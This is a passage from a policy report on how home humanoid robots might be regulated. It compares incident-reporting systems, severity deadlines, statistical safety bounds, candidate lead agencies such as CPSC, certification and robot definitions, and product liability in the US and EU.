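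Duplicate reports are a smaller problem. Two companies may report the same crash if they hold different information, and NHTSA gives such reports a shared incident number. A missing or wrong vehicle number can prevent NHTSA from matching the reports, so one crash may count as two.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

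*NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to the investigation of that crash. The system opened in April 1976 and has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the flight training site Boldmethod. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all use it.

The FAA pays for the aviation incident reporting system, but NASA runs it. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway reports it to NASA, whose staff remove identifying details, look for patterns and publish what they find. The regulation, which the flight school Angle of Attack reproduces, bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes.

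The pilot can also avoid a penalty if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* lists the conditions, which include filing within 10 days and having no FAA violation in the previous five years. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get this protection. The FAA gives up some penalties and in return learns about mistakes that only the people who made them could describe.

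Because the system is voluntary, the number of reports is a poor measure of how common a mistake is. Reports about one airport could increase because it has become more dangerous or because its pilots have become more willing to file them.

In robot incidents, remote operators and carers most resemble those pilots. An operator who looked away while the robot carried a knife past a child may be the only person who knows it happened. But operators have no federal licence to lose, so a regulator's promise of immunity would mean little to them. They would need protection from being sacked, which the aviation system does not itself provide. Makers should not get the same immunity, because a company could then report a dangerous defect confidentially and go on selling the robot.

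### When reports never arrive

The medical device system shows that many problems can go unreported even when the law requires reporting. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, and that serious problems were less likely to be reported than minor ones. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

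Device makers still often file reports late. In the medical journal BMJ, Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined more than 4 million reports that device makers filed between 2019 and 2022. About 71% arrived within the 30 days allowed, and about 9% took more than six months. Many of the rest had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late.

Even reports that reach the regulator may not help patients if doctors can't see them. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that FDA had let device makers send millions of malfunction reports to a database closed to the public. In 2016 the public database held fewer than 100 reports of problems with surgical staplers, while the closed one held nearly 10,000. FDA ended the arrangement and released the old data.

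### A common vocabulary for AI incidents

If regulators in several countries collect reports of robot incidents, they will need to describe similar events in similar terms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, include the harm, its severity, the people affected, the AI model and the task. Governments can adopt the framework, but it imposes no duty on robot makers.

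The OECD calls an event an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. If the event could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't, it is an AI hazard. It would therefore be an incident if a home robot broke a child's arm, and a hazard if the robot dropped a pan that missed everyone.

"Hazard" is too broad a category for home robots, though. The OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes*, a machine-generated entry in its AI news monitor, classifies NEO's launch as a hazard because remote operators might invade people's privacy. A robot spilling a pan of boiling water on the floor would be in the same category. The framework is a good basis for shared definitions, but a robot regulator would have to add its own severity levels and technical fields.

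### What to report, and how quickly

Ingold proposes that reports on home robots cover injuries, near misses, privacy violations, unexpected autonomous behaviour and cyber incidents. That range seems right. A duty to report only malfunctions would miss a case that Perlo and colleagues describe, in which a humanoid whose parts all work puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table and the glass breaks.

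But the duty can't cover every mistake. If a very reliable robot makes one error a day, the figure Rachman and colleagues give, 10,000 such robots would make 10,000 errors a day. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes about two hours of staff time, so reporting each error separately would take 20,000 hours a day. NHTSA expects its whole crash reporting programme to take companies 19,208 hours a year.

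The severity levels should therefore depend on what an event could plausibly have caused. One workable version, with deadlines borrowed partly from existing rules, would be:

| What happened | In the example household | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a life-threatening injury, or an outsider in control of the robot | The intruder | 24 hours |
| Another serious injury, or a secret recording of someone | The broken arm, the injured back, the guest | 5 days |
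| A near miss that could have killed or seriously injured someone | The slipping pan, the wrong pill | 5 days |
| Any other unexpected action | A dropped towel | A monthly total, with no separate report |

Unauthorized access to a robot belongs in the top row because someone who gets into one robot may be able to get into thousands the same night. The five-day deadline for the middle rows gives the maker time to collect the basic facts, but not to finish an investigation.

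Makers will disagree about what "could have" happened. NHTSA avoided this argument by defining a crash as a physical impact that causes damage or injury, or allegedly does. A robot regulator could similarly list events that the robot can detect, such as a fall, hard contact with a person, or a dropped object that is hot, sharp or heavy. Complaints from families and carers would also have to count, since a robot that mistakes one pill bottle for another doesn't detect the error.

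### What each report should contain

Each report should give the software version, because an update can change how every robot moves. NHTSA lets companies ask to keep the version secret. Allowing this for home robots would be a mistake, because families could not tell whether an injury elsewhere involved the software their own robot runs. A version number also reveals very little about how the software works.

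The report should also state who or what controlled the robot during the 30 seconds before the incident: the model, one of the maker's operators, a family member or an intruder. NHTSA uses the same 30-second window, and it suits robots too, because an operator might put a pan awkwardly in the robot's hand and then give control back to the model, which drops it.

To support those answers, the robot should save its sensor readings from a few minutes around the event. It is reasonable to keep joint positions, forces and commands for a year, because a family may complain late and a pattern may take months to appear. The EU's new machinery rules set the same period for some safety data. The robot should keep its own copy because a company's data collection can fail, as Tesla's did.

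All reports should go to one intake point, which would forward them to whichever authorities have jurisdiction. Which body should run it is a separate question. The care agency, the maker and the family would use the same incident number, so that their reports of one accident would not be counted as three. Staff at the intake point could also notice when robots in separate accidents, such as one that hurt a carer and another that dropped a pan, had received the same update.

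The public should get regular summaries of incidents that include the causes and software versions but leave out names and addresses. NHTSA publishes its crash data monthly, without the exact day or the full vehicle identification number. Robot summaries would need more care, because a description of an unusual household might identify it even without a name.

### How safe is a year without injuries?

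The most important thing missing from NHTSA's order is a measure of use, which for home robots would be hours of operation. If 10,000 robots each work 4 hours a day for a year, they work 14.6 million hours in total. If nobody is seriously injured in that time, the true rate of serious injury is probably low, but not necessarily zero.

If injuries happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is *e*<sup>−(rate × hours)</sup>. That chance is 5% when rate × hours is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3 divided by 14.6 million hours, or roughly one serious injury per 4.9 million hours.

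This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because a first year with no serious injuries among 10,000 robots would still be consistent with a rate of up to three a year. If the maker then put 100,000 robots into homes and people used them in the same way, the bound would allow up to 30 serious injuries a year.

The bound also depends on facts that a regulator may not have:

| What the regulator knows about a year with no reported serious injuries | 95% upper bound |
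|---|---|
| 10,000 robots worked 4 hours a day, and every serious injury would have been reported | One per 4.9 million hours |
| The same, but daily use was somewhere between 1 and 8 hours | Between one per 1.2 million and one per 9.7 million hours |
| The same as the first row, but a new model arrived each month and only the latest month counts | One per 400,000 hours |
| The same as the first row, but only 1% of serious injuries would have been reported | One per 49,000 hours |

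Nobody knows what share of robot injuries would be reported, so the last row uses the General Accounting Office's figure as a warning. If only 1% were reported, about 300 people could be seriously injured in a year and there would still be a 5% chance that no report arrived.

Whether an update should reset the count of hours depends on what changed. Giving the robot a new voice doesn't make the earlier hours less useful as evidence. Retraining the model can affect many tasks because the same parameters control them, so the maker should have to show why experience with the old model still applies. If it cannot, the count should restart, and evidence will build slowly even with a large fleet. After the first day without a serious injury, 10,000 robots would have worked only 40,000 hours, and the upper bound would be about three serious injuries a day across the fleet.

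Near misses help because they are more common than injuries. Suppose hot or heavy objects slip from a robot's hand once every 10,000 hours, or about four times a day across the fleet. If an update doubled that rate, the regulator could expect 56 slips a week instead of 28 and would easily notice the change. If serious injuries doubled from three a year to six, a year of data might not be enough to rule out chance. NHTSA can manage without near misses because it expects about 9,600 crash reports and updates a year, but a regulator of home robots would need them, at least in the early years.

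Total hours are still a crude measure, because a robot that spends most of its time standing in a corner will look safer than a busy one. Makers should at least give separate figures for hours spent moving, carrying things and operating under remote control. The remote-control hours would have made Tesla's three crashes much easier to interpret.

### Privacy, lawsuits and small firms

Many accidents can be explained without filming the kitchen, which might do more harm than the accident itself. Records of joint positions, motor forces and commands can show that a robot's hand opened too early without showing who was in the room. Explaining why a robot gave someone the wrong pill is harder, since an investigator would need to see the label as the robot saw it. The robot could save an image of only the object, delete it after 30 days unless someone reports a problem, and release it only with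 the family's agreement or under a legal order.

Those limits would leave some accidents unexplained, which is a real drawback. Without them, though, families who feared the recordings might switch off the sensors or never report anything. Guests and carers would also have good reason to object to a year of stored video they had not agreed to.

Makers fear that every report will become evidence in a lawsuit. Tesla argued for about a year that publishing its crash descriptions would harm it financially. When the descriptions were finally published, Electrek concluded that they largely cleared Tesla's cars of blame, so secrecy may have hurt the company more than it helped. Other companies' reports will not always be as favorable.

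A sensible compromise would keep CPSC's principle that a report is not an admission of fault, and add that a report cannot by itself prove a defect. The underlying logs should remain available to an injured person, who may have no other evidence. Keeping makers' reports secret would risk repeating the surgical stapler episode.

The cost to small firms is easier to estimate. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time, with an hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. At that rate, a company with 500 robots and 20 reportable events a year would spend about 40 hours a year on reports. Building reliable logging into the robot would cost far more, but a company that updates the software on robots used around children needs most of those logs anyway.

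Regulators could make reporting easier by providing a free form that the robot partly fills in. They should not exempt small firms from reporting serious injuries or near misses, because a start-up's robot can injure a child as badly as a large firm's can. Small fleets also produce little evidence by themselves. At 4 hours a day, 500 robots would work 730,000 hours in a year, so a year without serious injuries would only rule out rates above about one per 240,000 hours. It would make sense to pool reports from makers that use the same underlying model.

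### The slipping pan

In event 5, a pan of hot water slips in the robot's hand the day after an update. Under this design, the hand's sensors would register the loss of a heavy object, and the robot would save the readings from before and after the slip. The report would show that the model was in control, which software version it was running and how long the tendon had been in use. The family could add that someone was standing nearby. Because the water could have caused severe burns, the maker would have five days to file the report.

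One report would not settle whether the software or the tendon was to blame. The intake point would compare it with slips from other robots, allowing for the hours each had spent carrying things:

| Where slips become more common | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| In updated robots, whether their tendons are new or old | The update |
| In robots with old tendons, whichever software they run | Wear |
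| Only in updated robots with old tendons | The new software grips too weakly for a worn hand |

The comparison would work best if the maker had first sent the update to a randomly chosen half of its robots. With 10,000 robots and the slip rates above, the updated half might log 56 slips in two weeks and the other half 28, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Long before the two weeks were up, the maker could restore the old software or stop the robots from carrying hot liquids. It could replace the tendons later if they turned out to be the cause.

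## Should one agency lead, and which?

In the United States, CPSC is the most sensible agency to lead on home robots because it already has jurisdiction over most of them and over the physical injuries they are likely to cause. It would need more money and new powers to do the job well, and none of the robot bills in Congress would provide either. There are also serious arguments for waiting, creating a new body, requiring certification, or relying on courts and insurers, and Congress could combine several of these options.

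### Leaving the division as it is

There is a reasonable case for waiting and letting industry set the standards, as CPSC's acting chairman prefers. Almost no households have a humanoid yet, and the machines are changing so quickly that a rule written now could be out of date before many families owned one. Companies also have some reason to be careful even without a rule. Perlo and colleagues, who favour regulation, accept that safety could become a selling point, as privacy has for Apple. But they expect that competition to sell robots will push companies to be less careful. Customers also can't tell in a shop how a robot will react when a child grabs its leg.

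Liu argues that slow government is itself the main risk of embodied AI because it determines whether governments notice and limit other harms, such as lost jobs, in time. This argument does not require delay to do more direct harm than those losses. Liu counts a response only if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or delivers real support, so CPSC's 2021 forum on AI would not count. CPSC could fairly answer that a response is not yet overdue because nobody has shown that household humanoids are injuring people, although with its current hospital codes it might not notice such injuries when they happen.

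Liu concedes that there is little data on robots running general AI models, so the argument is a warning about the future. Liu's most useful proposal is to set triggers, thresholds that oblige officials to act once they are crossed. In Liu's warehouse example, a review would start if robots' working hours rose by more than 20% in a year while people's hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Congress could let industry write the standards for home robots but require CPSC to judge those standards once 10,000 robots were in homes, which is as many bookings as 1X took in five days.

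### Could CPSC take the lead?

Ingold wants robots to have "a single point of accountability", which could be an existing agency. Participants at a robotics meeting held by the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, also asked for more coordinated federal policy, including on standards and regulation.

A lead agency could receive every complaint about a home robot, pass on those it couldn't handle, and check that somebody dealt with them, without taking over the other agencies' work. By agreement, the FTC has dealt mainly with the advertising of over-the-counter medicines since 1971, and FDA with their labels. CPSC could sign similar agreements with OSHA, FDA and the FTC without waiting for Congress, and its Act already lets it share accident reports with other agencies. Each EU country must have a single liaison office for its market surveillance authorities, which is a modest version of a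 lead agency.

Agreements can't create new powers, however, so CPSC still couldn't approve a robot before sale or regulate how a maker trains its remote operators.

CPSC also has very little money for a job this size. Its last full appropriation was about $151 million, or roughly 45 cents per American. If 1X sold 100,000 robots a year at $20,000 each, its revenue would be $2 billion, about 13 times that appropriation. CPSC could still afford a specialist team. Twenty robotics engineers at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $5 million a year, or about 3% of the agency's budget. Hiring them while the agency is shrinking may be harder than paying them.

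In 2025 the White House proposed moving CPSC's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, which already includes FDA. Congress does not appear to have agreed. The move would end CPSC's independence and leave OSHA and the FTC outside the department, but it would let a single official decide who handles a robot that both lifts patients and folds laundry.

The other candidates look weaker. The FDA can demand evidence before sale, but only for medical devices. The FTC can act on privacy and security in almost any home robot, but has little experience with physical hazards such as a robot falling over. The FCC already authorises the radio in each new model, so Congress could add a safety check at that stage, but another organisation would have to do the safety testing.

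### A new body for robots

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the best-known case for a new body in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). The commission would mainly advise, bringing engineers and lawyers together and helping other agencies with questions they lacked the expertise to answer. Calo cites the Department of Transportation, which had to ask NASA's engineers to examine Toyota's electronics after drivers reported cars speeding up by themselves. CPSC could need similar help with a robot whose balance depends on a trained model.

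But Calo's commission would be an adviser, so it couldn't recall a robot. If CPSC decided not to pursue the slipping pan (event 5), the commission might work out why the pan slipped, but it couldn't order the maker to fix the hand.

Ingold suggests a "National Robotics Safety Board" as an alternative to a lead agency but doesn't say what powers it would have. The name resembles that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. A board like that would be good at finding the same fault in several companies' robots. To be the single point of accountability Ingold wants, it would also need authority from Congress to order recalls, and it would then largely duplicate CPSC.

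Representative Jay Obernolte and two colleagues introduced the *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026) in February, and four senators introduced a Senate version in June. The bill would set up a temporary commission of 18 members to study competitiveness and national security. Its subjects would include supply chains, recruitment and foreign governments' policies. The bill does not list household safety, though the commission could add other subjects. Household safety would be a natural addition, since Obernolte said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte at Robots Made in America* that humanoids could one day care for the elderly.

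The bill's supporters mostly want a national strategy for the industry. *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that the panel's final report would provide the groundwork for one. The robot maker Boston Dynamics also supports the bill. In *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (2026), its chief legal officer asked a House subcommittee for a risk-based national framework that would override state rules on safety standards, testing and commercial deployment. The company is reasonably worried about meeting 50 sets of rules, but if Congress overrode the states before a federal test existed, families could end up with less protection than they have now.

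Even if Congress passed the bill this month, the final report would not be due until early 2029. The bill will probably not pass. In September, the House recessed until after the midterm elections without acting on AI (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House went home early*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

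### Certification before sale

Perlo and colleagues would require robots to pass a safety evaluation before anyone could use them in public or at home. Each robot would come with a "model card" describing how the company trained it, how it performed in safety tests and where it should operate. Governments could then forbid using the robot anywhere else. This is the only proposal here that could reliably stop a badly designed robot before it hurt someone.

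The authors call identifying the regulator "a key starting point". They suggest either a national testing laboratory or private testers, and think it unrealistic to expect laboratories that test materials and locks to evaluate a robot run by AI. They also want the requirements to depend on the risk, so that a toy would not need the same tests as a driverless limousine. Ingold proposes four tiers:

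| Tier | What it covers | Ingold's risk level | Example at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI assistants that stay in one place | Low | A smart speaker |
| 2 | Mobile robots without autonomous arms | Moderate | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| 3 | Mobile robots with autonomous arms and hands | High | NEO folding laundry |
| 4 | Humanoids in elder care, child care or medical care | Highest | The same NEO helping an older woman to stand |

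Tiers determine how strict the test should be, but someone still has to devise the test and repeat it after updates. Suppose a maker had to show with 95% confidence that its robot falls less than once in 10,000 hours. It would need about 30,000 hours of operation without a fall, which would take 40 robots running day and night about a month. A company that released a new model every month would be testing continuously. Simulation would be quicker, but Perlo and colleagues warn that models trained in simulation often fail to act as intended in the real world.

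A more practical scheme would certify the features that change slowly, such as the robot's ability to recover its balance and a fixed limit on its force. Makers could themselves declare that new skills stay within those limits, much as drone makers do, and the regulator could check. Ingold admits that assessment before sale would add costs and could put American companies at a disadvantage, but this scheme should be much cheaper than testing every chore.

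Perlo and colleagues also borrow an idea from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which a company takes legal responsibility for how a car drives itself. One company could likewise be responsible for a home robot's hardware, model and operators, whoever supplied them. Liu would instead give each supplier duties in proportion to what it controls. That is fairer to a small firm that buys its model from a larger one, but a family with an injured child would find it much easier to deal with one company.

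The closest thing to a robot permit in the United States is a county proposal for businesses. In September, supervisors in San Mateo County, California, voted 4–0 to advance permits for businesses that use autonomous robots in the parts of the county outside its cities, according to Redwood City Pulse's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). Businesses would have to disclose safety information and plan for workers who lose their jobs. A family would not need a permit for its own robot, but a care agency that sent one to clients might. It is unclear whether the county has given final approval.

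Massachusetts lawmakers considered a bill against the misuse of robots, with exceptions for some government and research work, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The formal session ended on 31 July, and it is unclear whether the bill passed. Such a law might help punish the intruder in event 6, but it would not make the robot harder to break into.

### What counts as a robot?

Any law on robots has to define them, and federal lawmakers have tended to do so by body shape. In *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), Alden and Michael, research fellows at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examine two bills and argue that such definitions will soon be outdated.

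The Humanoid ROBOT Act would stop the federal government from buying humanoids from certain foreign suppliers, as The Robot Report explained. It defines a humanoid partly by whether its shape "resembles a human silhouette". A court would have to decide whether that phrase covers a robot with two arms and a wheeled base.

The GUARD Act would have security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other adversaries. Robots they had not reviewed within a year would face automatic restrictions, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026). The bill covers only robots that move on two or four limbs, so it would exclude one with wheels or six legs, even if that robot had the same cameras and security flaws. The FCC's July ban on new foreign-made robots applies regardless of how many legs they have, and it has made much of the bill redundant.

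A third measure, which the House passed in July, would bar the military from using Chinese robots, according to *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026). None of the three would change who investigates a robot accident in the home.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) offers lawmakers definitions that combine a robot's hardware with its level of autonomy:

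- A robot is non-autonomous if a person determines its movements, whether in advance or by remote control.
- It has low autonomy if it adapts its movements but follows a sequence of actions that people have specified.
- It has high autonomy if it works out the sequence itself, for instance after someone tells it to load the dishwasher.

Regulating by autonomy suits a law about what robots decide better than one about physical danger. NEO would drop from high autonomy to none whenever an operator took over, but it would hit a child just as hard if it fell. The foundation's proposal partly addresses this by letting lawmakers cover any robot whose hardware can run high-autonomy software. Body shape is also easier for a customs officer to check than how a robot plans its actions. The foundation's own definitions include legged and two-legged robots, so its advice is less sweeping than Alden and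 Michael's slogan, "Regulate autonomy, not anatomy".

Their criticism does apply to Ingold's top tier, which would leave out a wheeled robot that lifted patients. Replacing "humanoid" with "robot that physically assists people" would fix this.

Within weeks, San Mateo County seems to have moved away from defining robots by body shape. Its August resolution concerned commercial humanoids, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) describes the September ordinance as covering robots with lithium-ion batteries, cameras or sensors, and some autonomy.

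A definition can also be too broad. The definition in the National Commission on Robotics Act covers any machine that senses its environment, processes the information and acts on its surroundings. A washing machine that weighs the laundry and adjusts the water might qualify. This breadth would matter far more for a regulator that issued permits than for a panel that only writes reports.

### Can courts and insurers do the job?

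An injured person can sue without first working out which agency is responsible. Companies that expect to pay for injuries have a reason to prevent them, and their insurers have a reason to ask how they plan to do so. Relying on lawsuits would also spare makers from rules that don't suit their robots.

This approach will soon become stronger in Europe. EU countries must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products marketed after that date. It makes companies liable for defective products even if they were not careless. A maker remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply security updates needed to keep the product safe. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety.

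The directive makes defects easier to prove. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may have to show only that a defect was likely. The maker can rebut each presumption.

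American product liability is mostly state law, so the details vary:

| Question | EU, under the new directive | Typical US state |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Yes | Courts disagree about software by itself, but a robot that contains it is clearly a product |
| Who must prove the defect? | The injured person, unless the court presumes it | The injured person, though a jury can sometimes infer it from the accident |
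| Can she get the maker's records? | Yes, if her claim is plausible and the request is proportionate | Yes, and pretrial disclosure usually goes further |
| Is the maker liable for a faulty update? | Yes, if it controlled the update | Often, but the legal grounds vary |

American plaintiffs can usually claim a design defect, a manufacturing defect or inadequate warnings. Ian Stewart, in his CLM article, thinks all three apply to home robots but none fits well. A design claim is especially difficult because the robot's behaviour depends on a trained model that keeps changing, rather than on a drawing an expert can examine. Courts may adapt. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed, as long as it concerned defects in the app and not the ideas the chatbot expressed.

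Some lawmakers want to settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide, but it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products and make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill was still in committee in mid-November. If it covered talking robots at all, it would do more for people harmed by following a robot's bad advice than for people physically injured by one falling on them.

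Ingold would use liability to reward companies that follow a recognised safety framework. Those companies would be liable only if they had been careless, while others would be liable even if they had been careful. At present, complying with a CPSC rule does not protect a maker from claims under state law. Ingold's proposal would give makers a strong reason to comply, but also another reason to write a weak standard. Ingold accepts that the idea works only if someone first defines compliance for each tier.

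Insurers are unlikely to fill the gap soon, because they normally set prices from past claims and there are almost none for household humanoids. An insurer could still refuse to cover a maker that kept no safety logs. The family's own policy may help less, because American home insurance typically covers the owner's liability to visitors but not to relatives who live there.

Lawsuits also miss much of what a regulator needs to know. Nobody can claim for an injury that didn't happen, so the slipping pan would never lead to a lawsuit. The guest whom an operator recorded could not claim under the EU directive, because it does not compensate for loss of privacy alone. But in most American states the carer with the injured back could sue the robot's maker, though not the agency that employs her, because workers' compensation replaces claims against employers.

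Whether it is worth suing over the child's broken arm could depend on the country. In Munich, the family could argue that a robot that falls over while carrying laundry has obviously malfunctioned. If the court agreed, the maker would have to show that the robot was not defective. In Ohio, a family that blamed the design would normally have to show that a safer design was technically feasible, which would probably require an expert in robot balance. The expert could easily cost more than a court would award for an arm that healed in two months.
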